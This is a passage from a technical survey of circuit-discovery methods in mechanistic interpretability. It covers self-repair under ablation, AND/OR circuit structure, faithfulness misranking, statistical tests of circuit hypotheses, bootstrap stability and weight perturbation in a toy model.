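Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, connects redundancy to overdetermination, an old puzzle about causation. Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment, and the bottle shatters. It would have shattered without Suzy's rock, and also without Billy's, so considering the absence of each rock separately suggests that neither broke the bottle. In the related case of preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's would have broken the bottle if hers had missed. Preemption is easier to find in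 a network because a researcher who knows the active component can remove it and see which others start to matter, whereas overdetermination provides no such starting point.

Mueller recommends ablating sets of components, chosen by a greedy search because testing every combination is infeasible. Mueller also recommends inserting a component's activation where it is normally absent, as well as removing it where it is present. In 2024, Mueller acknowledged that nobody had yet demonstrated true overdetermination in a large language model. When several components have the same effect, their contributions usually add up, so removing any one of them still does measurable damage.

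### Self-repair in language models

Researchers had already found preemption in language models, in the backup heads of the indirect-object circuit. Wang and colleagues suspected that these heads came from dropout, which switches off random units during training and so favours networks with backup components.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ruled out dropout as a general explanation by finding the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without it. They compared two measures of a layer's importance on 1,209 factual prompts. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that logit changes when they ablate the layer and let later layers respond. They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because ablation removes the layer's direct contribution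 and might also break later layers. Instead, the total effect was smaller for most prompts and layers.

When McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. At middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. McGrath and colleagues therefore warn against treating a component as unimportant just because ablating it does little damage.

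Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the effect in single attention heads and on general training text. They define it as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE,

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head with a direct effect of 0.5 is ablated and the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair across several families of models. It was usually partial and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the loss, so the model predicted better without the head.

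Some of this repair happens without any backup. Before computing the logits, the model applies LayerNorm, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division amplifies whatever is left. By a rough estimate, this offsets 30% of a head's direct effect. Another part of the repair comes from neurons that counteract the head. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x.

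To reduce these side effects, Rushing and Nanda suggest either avoiding zero ablation, which changes the size of the stream most, or holding LayerNorm's scale at its original value. They are not very worried about circuit searches, because a few components matter far more than the rest and partial repair rarely hides them. A search could still wrongly include or exclude components near the cut-off.

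They also doubted that self-repair has a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does: later units already oppose the ablated component in the intact model, and the ablation releases that opposition. To test this, they weakened a signal by degrees. In four models that judged statements true or false, they found one or two neurons that carried about half of the effect on the verdict. They then set these neurons to different levels λ, where 1 is the normal activation, −1 is the activation on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between. For each later unit r, they fitted a line to its contribution to the verdict:

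E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r·λ.

A negative slope γ_r means that the unit contributes more as the signal weakens. The contribution of a backup that switched on would instead stay flat up to some threshold and then rise. Of 81 units, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, 52 of them negative. Lines fitted at three signal levels predicted the contributions at two others with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. On this account, zero, mean and resample ablation all remove an uncontrolled amount of signal that differs between prompts, so experimenters should vary the amount deliberately. However, the evidence covers only one task and the indirect-object circuit, where seven of the ten testable heads fitted the pattern.

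Under either account, the damage from ablating a head understates what the head contributes in the intact model, so a small drop is weak evidence that the head is unnecessary. The accounts differ on sufficiency, because a backup head can do the ablated head's job by itself, while a unit that merely stops suppressing the answer may not be able to.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that removing the three main Name Movers from GPT-2 small lowered its logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing them along with the eight known backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the individual removals added together. They also prove that measurements of single components in the intact model can't always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant part, since neither has any effect while the main component is working.

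Their remedy is to ablate each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once with the main components already removed, and to rank the candidates by how much their effect grows. This ranked the known backups above other heads with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.603 for ordinary single ablation. When they removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the AUC fell to about 0.40, so the method was responding to the loss of the Name Movers in particular. It was less successful beyond this example, where its ranking agreed only weakly with a separate measure of repair (0.123 on average in 12 tests across several kinds of heads). It also requires the researcher to know the main components in advance.

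### AND, OR and additive connections

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) classify a node's incoming connections by how they combine. The node needs every connection in an AND, but any one of them is enough in an OR. In the additive type, which they call ADDER, each connection contributes a share.

The two-copy model can illustrate all three. Taking the maximum of u₁ and u₂ gives an OR, taking the minimum gives an AND, and taking the average makes the copies additive. With zero ablation, agreement with the intact model is:

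| Rule | Type | Both copies working | One working | Neither working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | AND | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Maximum | OR | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Average | additive | 100% | 75% | 50% |

Most circuit searches start from a clean run and corrupt one connection at a time, which Chen and colleagues call noising. In the table, noising reduces the working copies from two to one, which lowers agreement for the AND and additive types but not for the OR type. Denoising starts from a corrupted run and restores one connection, which increases the working copies from none to one. This raises agreement for the OR and additive types but not for the AND type. Chen and colleagues therefore run both searches and label a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and additive if both do.

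The AND, OR and additive labels were checked on the indirect-object task by removing one or two connections into the same node of GPT-2 small. Removing two AND connections did about as much damage as removing one. Removing a single OR connection did little damage. For additive connections, removing two did much more damage than removing one.

These types explain why tests of necessity and sufficiency can lead to different circuits. The smallest sufficient circuit contains every AND and additive connection but only one connection from each OR. If that circuit is deleted from the model, the omitted OR connections can sustain the behaviour, making the circuit look unnecessary. The smallest circuit whose removal stops the behaviour contains every OR and additive connection but only one from each AND, so it would fail a sufficiency test because its ANDs are incomplete.

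To remedy this, Chen and colleagues combine noising and denoising in one search. On three tasks, the circuits this search found were about as faithful as circuits of the same size found by noising alone, and deleting them did more damage. The results also varied less between runs, because the search no longer picked one connection from each OR arbitrarily.

However, the labels depend partly on the search algorithm. One kind of algorithm found nearly equal numbers of the three types, while another found mostly additive connections, so the proportions don't necessarily describe the model. The scheme also has no label for parts that cancel each other out. It would label such a pair additive, because corrupting either part changes the answer and so does restoring either one in a corrupted run. Removing both parts at once would reveal the mistake.

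### When the remaining parts receive altered inputs

A sufficiency test replaces signals from outside the circuit, and the parts inside it then compute with those replacements, so the choice of replacement can affect how candidate circuits compare. Suppose the candidates are the age part and the smoking input of the original small model. Keeping the age part and ablating smoking gives 75% agreement, whether the replacement is zero, the mean or a resampled value. Keeping smoking and ablating the age part gives 50% with zero, 62.5% with resampling and 75% with the mean. The age part therefore looks better with zero or resampling, but the two candidates tie with the mean.

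The problem is common in real networks. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention produce internal states outside the network's natural range. Some of these states are harmless, but others distort the conclusion.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether a faithfulness score can choose the wrong circuit as a result. They compared circuits of equal size, so that neither had an advantage from containing more of the model. Each circuit received two scores:

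- F, its faithfulness on 100 prompts, is the negative KL divergence between the model's output distribution and the circuit's. It can use resampling, mean or zero ablation.
- Q, its behaviour on 100 other prompts, is the share of the intact model's answers that the circuit reproduces, including wrong answers. It always uses resampling.

If B is the circuit with the higher Q and W is the other, the pair is misranked when

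Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B).

In the first experiment, Geng and colleagues made the candidates by taking circuits from earlier research and swapping some of their components for others. They used no search algorithm, so any misranking had to come from the evaluation. Resampling misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs on four tasks in pretrained language models, and 0.7% to 16.3% on ten smaller models built to contain known mechanisms.

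The replacement value made a large difference on Greater-Than, a task in which the model completes a sentence such as "The strike lasted from 1732 to 17" with a later year. For this task, Q counts valid later years rather than matches with the model's answer. Resampling misranked 4.4% of pairs, while zero ablation misranked 53.4%, about as many as random ranking would. In the misranked pairs, the circuit with the better faithfulness score had a Q 25.5 percentage points lower on average.

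They then ran four search algorithms and compared each algorithm's own outputs with one another. ACDC prunes connections by testing them one at a time, EAP and EAP-IG estimate each connection's effect from gradients, and Edge-SP learns which connections to keep. On the four language-model tasks, the results were:

| Algorithm | Misranked with resampling | Average loss in Q | Misranked with zeros | Average loss in Q |
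|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points | 44.1% | 4.1 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points | 37.6% | 1.4 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points | 39.9% | 1.4 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 points | 42.9% | 11.8 points |

The losses under resampling are small. With 100 test prompts, a loss of one point is one prompt, so many of these pairs were nearly tied. But among the hand-made candidates for the same four tasks, 333 of the 2,879 misrankings under resampling led to a loss of at least 5 points. Among the algorithms' outputs, scoring by logit difference or probability difference produced misrankings about as often as scoring by KL divergence.

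To test whether altered inputs were responsible, Geng and colleagues selected 100 pairs from the algorithms' outputs that differed in Q by at least half a point and were misranked on both sets of prompts. They left the circuits unchanged but restored the intact model's signals on some of the connections outside them. They tried up to 50 combinations of connections for each pair, and found one that corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts for 96 of the 100 pairs. For 60 of those, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough, typically the connections into a single node.

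This is good evidence that altered inputs contribute to the misrankings, but the paper acknowledges its limits. The restored signals may carry information that the circuit could not compute for itself, so the procedure can help diagnose a ranking but is not a better way to score circuits. More importantly, Q itself uses resampling. The "better" circuit is the one that reproduces more answers under one particular ablation, and it may do so partly because it tolerates resampled signals. When F also uses resampling, both scores come from the same kind of altered run, so the immediate reason they disagree is that F compares whole distributions and Q compares answers.

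A high faithfulness score can still show that a circuit is sufficient given a particular set of replacements. It is weaker evidence that the circuit explains the model better than another circuit of the same size with a slightly lower score. Geng and colleagues suggest that search methods should also identify the outside signals a circuit depends on and test whether the sources of those signals belong in the circuit, but they don't offer a finished remedy.

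### Circuits that miss the model's errors

Average scores can also hide a circuit's failures when the model is rarely wrong. On the indirect-object task, GPT-2 small chose the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 test sentences. A circuit that always gave the correct name would match GPT-2 small's choice in more than 99% of the sentences but reproduce none of its mistakes.

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* therefore measures agreement separately on the sentences that the model gets right and those it gets wrong. It tested the hand-built circuit and circuits from three search algorithms. Under mean ablation, the circuits reproduced 97.3% to 99.5% of the model's correct choices but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors. With only two names to choose from, random guessing would have reproduced about half of the errors. The circuits tended to favour the correct name even when GPT-2 did not. The hand-built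 circuit reproduced a share of errors near the bottom of that range, despite a faithfulness score of 0.956 out of 1.

Giving the errors more weight during the search helped only partly. In one test, making them count for half of the training objective raised agreement on errors from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered agreement on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%. Another possible explanation is that the errors are close calls, which any small disturbance could reverse. The paper tested this by comparing errors with correct answers that the model had chosen by similar margins. The gap in agreement shrank considerably on some multiple-choice science questions, but it remained for every indirect-object circuit. Some circuits for other tasks did better, including one for completing Python documentation that reproduced 69.4% of errors and 65.6% of correct choices.

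Restoring omitted heads to the hand-built circuit introduced 137 errors. When the experimenters replaced the information that the added heads read from the object with information from the word "snack", the circuit switched back to the correct name in 107 of these cases. GPT-2's choice of recipient apparently depends in part on the object being given. The usual account, in which the model lists the names and drops the repeated one, gives the object no role.

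These circuits are nearly sufficient for doing the task correctly, but not for reproducing what the model does. The results also complicate claims about necessity, because a head that barely affects the average score can decide the answer in the few cases where the model fails. The paper recommends reporting agreement on correct answers and on errors separately, over a range of circuit sizes, and counting an error as reproduced only if the circuit gives the same wrong answer. It treats this test as necessary but not sufficient, since a circuit can match an error for the wrong reason. In one follow-up, simply shifting the circuit's output towards the subject's name reproduced at least as many errors as using replacement values from sentences that the model got wrong.

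## Statistical tests of ablation results

An ablation score means little without a comparison. The indirect-object circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small recovers 87% of the model's logit difference, but that figure alone doesn't show whether most subgraphs of the same size would do as well, or how much it would change with other sentences. Statistical tests compare the score with what chance alone would produce.

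*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) sets out five tests and applies them to six circuits from earlier research. The sufficiency and partial necessity tests compare a circuit with random ones. The equivalence, independence and minimality tests compare it with an ideal circuit, which is perfectly faithful, fully necessary and minimal.

### Sufficiency and partial necessity

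A hypothesis test begins with a null hypothesis, the claim that the experimenter tries to refute. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. When the p-value is at or below a level fixed in advance, usually 5%, the experimenter rejects the null hypothesis. Otherwise they retain it, which means only that the data did not refute it.

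In the sufficiency test, the null hypothesis is that the candidate circuit beats fewer than 90% of random circuits:

P( F(M, C*) < F(M, Cʳ) ) < 0.9.

Here C* is the candidate, Cʳ is a random circuit, and F(M, C) is the average squared difference between the model's score and the circuit's, so a lower F means a more faithful circuit. The test statistic is the number of random circuits with a higher F than the candidate.

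Shi and colleagues drew 100 random circuits for each test. A candidate that truly beats 90% of random circuits would beat 95 or more of the 100 with probability 5.8%, and 96 or more with probability 2.4%. A candidate therefore has to beat at least 96 to pass at the 5% level.

This rule protects against passing a mediocre circuit, but it can also fail a good one. The power of a test is the probability that it rejects a false null hypothesis. A candidate that truly beats 95% of random circuits would win 96 or more comparisons only 44% of the time, so the test's power for that candidate is 44%. With 1,000 random circuits, the candidate would pass almost every time.

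Shi and colleagues build a random circuit by adding random paths from the model's input to its output until the circuit has the number of edges they want. They can make the test harder by using larger random circuits. If the candidate circuit is responsible for all of the model's performance on the task, a random circuit should match the candidate's performance about as often as it happens to contain the whole candidate.

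The partial necessity test removes circuits instead of isolating them. Its null hypothesis is that removing the candidate is worse than removing a random circuit at most 90% of the time:

P( F(M, M∖C*) > F(M, M∖Cʳ) ) ≤ 0.9,

where M∖C is the model with C ablated. The statistic is again a count out of 100. The random circuits can come from the candidate's complement or from the whole model, in which case they may include some of the candidate's own edges.

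### Equivalence, independence and minimality

For the equivalence test, Shi and colleagues compare the circuit and the model on each input and record which gets the higher task score. If they perform equally well, each should win about half the time. The null hypothesis is

| P( s(C*) > s(M) ) − ½ | < ε,

where s is the task score and ε is a tolerance, which they set to 0.1. The statistic is the distance between one half and the circuit's observed share of wins. Rejecting the null hypothesis means that the circuit and the model are probably not equivalent.

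The null hypothesis of the independence test is that the scores of the model with the circuit removed are unrelated to the intact model's scores on the same inputs. This should hold if the circuit alone is responsible for the model's performance on the task. The test statistic is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which measures both linear and nonlinear association. To get a p-value, the experimenter shuffles the intact model's scores among the inputs many times and recalculates HSIC after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a higher HSIC than the real pairing.

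The minimality test looks for unnecessary edges. The effect of removing an edge e from a circuit C is

δ(e, C) = E | s(C) − s(C without e) |,

the average change in the circuit's score. To judge whether this effect is small, an experimenter needs to know what removing an unnecessary edge usually does, but they don't know in advance which edges are unnecessary. Shi and colleagues get around this by adding a random path to the circuit and then removing one of the new edges. They assume that the added path contributes nothing. For a real edge e*, the null hypothesis is that its effect exceeds the effect of more than 90% of these added edges:

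P( δ(e*, C*) > δ(eᴵ, Cᴵ) ) > 0.9,

where Cᴵ is the enlarged circuit and eᴵ is the added edge. The statistic is the number of added edges with a smaller effect than e*. If the experimenter rejects the null hypothesis, they have found an unnecessary edge.

This test runs once for every edge, which creates a multiple comparisons problem. If 100 necessary edges are tested independently at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm can be as high as 99.4%. Shi and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the level by the number of tests, so each of 100 edges would have to reach 0.05%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm to 5% at most, but makes unnecessary edges harder to detect. They call a circuit minimal if the test flags none of its edges, so the correction makes a circuit more likely to be called minimal, especially if it has many edges. A large sample of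 added edges partly offsets this. They used 10,000 for each of the two GPT-2 circuits and 1,000 for each of the others.

When a study runs many tests, the Bonferroni correction can be too strict. Bayat Makou and colleagues instead use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the rejected null hypotheses. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times 0.05/m, and rejects the null hypotheses for that p-value and all those before it.

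### Results on six circuits

Two of the six circuits come from compiled transformers like the one Miller and colleagues tested, so the right circuit is known. The other four come from trained models and cover the indirect-object task, Greater-Than, the Python-documentation task, and induction, which means continuing a pattern that appeared earlier in the text (for example, completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley").

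| Circuit | Equivalence (circuit's share of wins) | Independence (p-value) | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | pass (always tied) | pass (1.000) | pass |
| Induction | fail (3%) | pass (0.669) | pass |
| Indirect object | fail (24%) | fail (0.01) | fail |
| Greater-Than | fail (7%) | fail (below 0.001) | fail |
| Python documentation | fail (10%) | fail (0.01) | unclear |

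The published table shows these results as ticks and crosses. A tick must mean that the circuit passed, although the caption defines it as a rejected null hypothesis. The induction circuit has a tick for independence, but its p-value of 0.669 is far too high for a rejection. The compiled circuits, which are correct by design, have ticks throughout.

The paper's main text describes the Python-documentation circuit as minimal, but an appendix states that only the induction and compiled circuits passed, and that fewer than half of the Python-documentation circuit's edges matter significantly more than the added ones. The compiled circuits' pass on equivalence did not come from the test. These circuits match their models exactly, so neither ever outperforms the other, and the test would have counted zero wins and rejected a perfect copy. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't handle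 this case.

To find out how many edges the non-minimal circuits could lose, they removed edges one after another, starting with the least important. They could remove about half of the Greater-Than circuit's edges and about a fifth of the indirect-object circuit's without reducing faithfulness. The indirect-object circuit's faithfulness rose and fell as they removed edges, which they attribute to its more complex mechanism, including heads that make the right answer less likely.

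The circuits did better when compared with random circuits. The indirect-object and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the full model's edges, and the induction and Python-documentation circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 30%. All four passed the partial necessity test when the random circuits came from their complements, and all but the Python-documentation circuit passed when the random circuits came from the whole model.

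For the indirect-object and Greater-Than tasks, removing the entire model did less damage than removing only the circuit when activations were replaced with those from a matched input, but not when they were replaced with zeros. This may be because a model with every activation replaced runs normally on the matched input, whereas a model with only its circuit replaced combines signals from two different inputs. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge it by.

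### The trouble with retained null hypotheses

A circuit passes the equivalence, independence and minimality tests when they detect no flaw in it. With little data, the tests will usually detect no flaw, so a circuit is more likely to pass when the evidence is weak.

Suppose a model outscores its circuit on 70% of all inputs, and an experimenter compares the two on 20 inputs with a two-sided sign test, whose null hypothesis is that each side wins half the time. The test rejects this hypothesis at the 5% level only if one side wins at least 15 times, which happens about 42% of the time. More often than not, the experimenter would retain the null hypothesis and might report that the circuit performs as well as the model. With a tolerance of 0.1, as in the equivalence test above, one side would have to win at least 17 times, and the experimenter would detect the difference only 11% of the time.

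Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their tests miss real differences. This matters most for the induction circuit, the only circuit from a trained model that passed the independence test. Its dataset contains 40 sequences, so the p-value of 0.669 is compatible with either complete independence or a dependence too weak to detect with so few sequences.

The remedy is to make the difference the null hypothesis. Despite its name, the equivalence test described above starts by assuming equivalence. What statisticians usually call an equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption:

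| P( s(C*) > s(M) ) − ½ | ≥ ε.

With ε at 0.1, the experimenter must rule out true win rates of 40% or less and of 60% or more, with a one-sided test for each. With 20 inputs, no result can pass both tests, because one requires at least 13 wins and the other at most 7. With 100 inputs, the circuit would need 49 to 51 wins. With 300, it would need 135 to 165, and a circuit that truly wins half the time would land in that range about 93% of the time. A small sample therefore makes a circuit less likely to pass, whereas before it made passing more likely.

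The same reversal works for minimality. The experimenter would assume each edge is unnecessary and try to refute that assumption. To reverse the independence test, they would first have to decide how much dependence is too little to matter.

Researchers who report no difference can at least state how large a difference their test could have missed. Bayat Makou and colleagues do this for their comparison of copying circuits across word frequencies. They estimate that their test had 80% power only for same-frequency advantages of at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, so it could easily have missed smaller ones.

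To check that their procedure could find a difference where one existed, they also trained small transformers to either copy a word from the prompt or answer from a memorized list, depending on a cue. In six of these models, direct ablation confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components, and the procedure then found circuits that differed in both structure and function. This positive control makes their negative result more convincing, although the difference in the small transformers may have been much larger and so easier to find.

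### How circuits change with the data

The tests so far take a circuit as given, but the circuit comes from a search on a limited sample of inputs. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the circuit changes when the sample does. They used the gradient-based search EAP-IG on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. The tasks were indirect object identification, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement.

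They mainly used the bootstrap, drawing examples at random from a dataset, with repeats allowed, to make a new dataset of the same size. They made 100 such datasets and ran the whole search on each. The variation among the resulting circuits indicates how much circuits would vary between fresh samples. They also tried paraphrased prompts and new datasets from the same or a similar source.

They compared two circuits with edge sets A and B using the Jaccard index, |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, which is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits that share no edges. They also recorded each circuit's error, the share of inputs on which its answer differs from the model's.

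| What changed | Average Jaccard index | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 44% |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

If two circuits are the same size, an index of 0.561 means they share about 72% of their edges. The 0.561 is an average of values that range from 0.33 for the instruction-tuned Llama model on Greater-Than to 1.00 for GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement.

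The near-maximal stability that the table shows for paraphrasing is not directly comparable with the bootstrap result, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the subject-verb prompts. On the five combinations of model and task that have figures for both, the average index is 0.43 under the bootstrap and 0.80 under paraphrasing. In some cases, the bootstrap circuits also matched the model's answers much less often. For the base Llama model on the indirect-object task, they gave a different answer from the model 66% of the time, compared with 16% for the circuits from paraphrased prompts. Some of the instability may therefore come from searches that never found a good circuit.

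Much of the variation comes from the effects of individual edges. Méloux and colleagues measured exact edge effects in GPT-2 small by ablating each edge on one input at a time. The standard deviation across inputs was often about half the mean effect. When the effects were estimated from gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. A search averages these noisy effects and applies a cut-off, so a slight change in the average can move an edge in or out of the circuit.

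The choice of intervention also matters. In another experiment on GPT-2 small, they added random noise to the numbers that represent each token, at amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. The relative variability of the Jaccard index was highest at an amplitude of about 0.2. They also varied several search settings at once and collected 330 circuits for Greater-Than. Of the model's 32,491 edges, 464 appeared in at least one circuit, and only seven appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

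Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers report bootstrap results alongside any circuit. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average Jaccard index is at least 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. Of their eight combinations of model and task, only GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement meets this standard.

Two circuits can have a low index and still work the same way. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran their search three times for each word frequency, with new words each time. In the largest model, pairs of circuits for the same frequency had an average index of only 0.385. But in every model except the smallest, a core of edges shared across most frequencies recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Instability therefore seriously weakens the claim that a particular edge belongs to the circuit, or that a search has found the only circuit. It matters less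 for the claim that a given circuit is sufficient, because the experimenter can test that directly on new inputs.

### Why beating random subgraphs is a low bar

Comparisons with random subgraphs are still common in 2026. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each of their 75 circuits with 100 random edge sets of the same size, and every circuit outperformed all 100. Removing a circuit reduced the model's accuracy to zero in 69 cases and to 0.44% (one correct answer in 225) in the other six.

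If a circuit beats all 100 random sets, this shows only that it beats at least 97% of such sets, at the 5% level. More importantly, most random sets are very easy to beat. In the small model, six edges connect the two inputs to the final comparison. One poor candidate consists of three of them, the route from age through the first ReLU unit, which responds only to ages above 50. With everything else fixed at its mean, this candidate agrees with the intact model on 62.5% of people. Of the 20 ways to choose three edges from six, 14 include no complete route from an input to the comparison, so they give everyone the same answer and agree with the model on 50% of people. The candidate beats all 14, even though it doesn't use smoking and gives a 30-year-old and a 50-year-old the same answer.

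In a large model, nearly every small random set of edges is broken in this way. The circuits from the largest Pythia model contain about 2.8% of its edges. Copying a sequence relies on a chain of heads. One head attends to the previous token and feeds another, which finds the earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed. A random set of that size would contain any particular chain of three edges about once in 46,000 draws. Bayat Makou and colleagues did not require their random sets to be connected, so their baseline is weaker than the random paths of Shi and colleagues.

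In their results, circuits that differed in many of their edges all achieved the same perfect record, so the comparison can't identify which edges belong. It also can't be used to test a claim about what a circuit computes. The comparison also favors the circuit, because a search picked it for its high score, while the random sets weren't selected for anything.

### Harder comparisons

*Circuit Condensation* includes several more demanding controls. Its method retrains a model through a small set of added weights while pruning edges, which concentrates one behaviour in fewer edges. The resulting circuits are parts of the retrained models, but in the median run the circuit chose the same answer as the original model on 96.5% of test examples. The study covers four tasks in eight models, with three runs of each combination.

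The usual test compares removing a circuit with removing the same number of random edges. On the indirect-object task, removing the circuit reduced median accuracy from 0.99 to 0.52, about chance, while removing random edges left it at 0.98. The difference was smaller for subject-verb agreement, where accuracy fell from 0.74 to 0.22 without the circuit and to 0.62 without the random edges.

A fairer test retrains the model to work through the random edges. The experimenters kept a random set of edges the same size as the circuit and retrained the model for up to four times as many steps as in one round of the main method. No random set came within five percentage points of the circuit's accuracy in any of the 32 combinations of task and model. This makes it unlikely that retraining alone could have made an arbitrary set of edges work.

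Another control swaps each head that feeds directly into the output for a different head from the same layer. The altered circuit has the same size and nearly the same shape, so it can't fail just because it is disconnected. Accuracy fell by a median of 0.62, and 30 of the 32 circuits did no better than guessing. Adding a random edge had no effect, so the damage came from losing the selected heads. This is much better evidence that those particular heads matter than outperforming scattered edges would be.

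The experimenters tested 19 circuits with at most 13 edges for minimality by trying every subset of edges, which required no random baseline. Eleven circuits contained no smaller subset that met the accuracy requirement. Seven of the other eight had one to three unnecessary edges, and the eighth had 12 edges when 3 would have been enough. Testing edges one at a time would have been less accurate. When the experimenters removed pairs of edges in 48 runs, every circuit had at least one pair whose joint effect differed from the sum of the two separate effects.

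The study also avoids the common mistake of treating related runs as independent, which exaggerates significance. Its main comparison is with circuits that EAP-IG found in the original models. The condensed circuits were smaller in 30 of the 32 combinations, and a sign test on those 32 results gives a p-value of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. Treating all 96 runs as independent would have given about 10⁻²⁹, but the three runs of each combination share a model and a dataset. The paper compares the condensed circuits with five alternatives in total and corrects for multiple comparisons with the Holm method, which tests the smallest p-value as strictly as Bonferroni does and each larger one less strictly. All five differences remained significant.

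## Weight perturbation: changing the parameters by degrees

In weight perturbation, the experimenter changes the weights by a chosen amount and then runs the edited model normally, whereas ablation overwrites activations while the model runs. A weight edit applies to every input, so there is no need to choose a second input or an average to supply a replacement value. The edit can also be small, which lets the experimenter test claims about the parameters themselves, such as how strongly a particular weight affects the age at which the small model raises a flag.

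### Cutting one weight in the small model

The small model flags non-smokers below 35 and above 65, and smokers below 45 and above 55. The unit that responds to ages over 50, ReLU(a − 50), has an output weight of 0.1. If an experimenter multiplies this weight by k, the score above age 50 becomes

z = 0.1k·(a − 50) + s − 1.5,

so the upper boundary moves to 50 + 15/k for non-smokers and 50 + 5/k for smokers.

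Cutting the weight by 25% makes k equal to 0.75. The non-smokers' upper boundary moves from 65 to 70, the oldest age in the population, so the only non-smokers the model still flags are those under 35. The share of non-smokers flagged falls from 25% to 12.5%. Nobody under 50 gets a different answer, because the unit outputs 0 for all of them.

Repeating the cut at several sizes gives a dose-response curve:

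| Output weight | Upper boundary, non-smokers | Upper boundary, smokers | Non-smokers flagged | Smokers flagged | Agreement with the intact model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 65 | 55 | 25% | 75% | 100% |
| 0.075 | 70 | 56.7 | 12.5% | 70.8% | 91.7% |
| 0.05 | none | 60 | 12.5% | 62.5% | 87.5% |
| 0.025 | none | 70 | 12.5% | 37.5% | 75% |
| 0 | none | none | 12.5% | 37.5% | 75% |

Agreement is the same for a 75% cut as for complete removal, because by then every answer that could change has changed. The average score falls by 0.5·(1 − k), in direct proportion to the cut, so it is a better measure of how much the unit contributes.

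The output weight of the other unit, ReLU(50 − a), serves as a control. It is also 0.1, and cutting it by 25% also halves the share of non-smokers flagged. The totals correctly show that the two weights are equally important, but they don't show that this weight affects people under 50 and the first affects people over 50.

Perturbing one unit can also test the rival hypothesis that risk rises steadily with age. This function, 0.05·(a − 30), equals 1 + 0.05·ReLU(a − 50) − 0.05·ReLU(50 − a), so a model could compute it with the same two units. In that model, cutting the over-50 unit's weight by 25% would leave 16.7% of non-smokers flagged instead of 12.5%, and no smoker's answer would change. Scaling the output of the whole age part by 0.75 would not distinguish the two models, because both would then flag no non-smokers and two thirds of smokers. The test works because it changes one unit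 separately from the rest of the age part. The change need not be small, since removing the over-50 unit entirely would also distinguish the models.

### Ways of changing a weight

| Change | Formula | What sets the dose |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | w′ = k·w | k |
| Adding a constant | w′ = w + c | c |
| Multiplicative Gaussian noise | w′ = w·(1 + ε), with ε drawn from N(0, σ²) | σ, and the share of weights affected |
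| Pruning | w′ = 0 | the number of weights |
| Low-rank removal | W′ = W(I − uuᵀ) | the number of directions u |

Because the noise is random, experimenters repeat the test with different seeds, the numbers that fix the random draws. Averaging the results across runs can hide changes in opposite directions. In the small model, a draw that lowers the over-50 weight by 25% reduces the flagged share of non-smokers to 12.5%, and a draw that raises it by 25% increases the share to 32.5%. The average is 22.5%, close to the original 25%, even though the first draw changes the answer for 12.5% of non-smokers and the second for 7.5%. Counting changed answers within each run avoids this cancellation.

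The control weights should match the candidate subgraph's weights in number and preferably in size. Multiplicative noise changes large weights more than small ones in absolute terms, so a subgraph with large weights can look important compared with a random set of small weights.

Low-rank removal edits a whole weight matrix W, which maps an incoming activation a to an output Wa. If u is a unit vector, replacing W with W(I − uuᵀ) subtracts (Wu)(u·a) from the output. This term is W's response to the part of a that lies along u, and W's response to the rest of a stays the same.

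### How weight removal relates to patching

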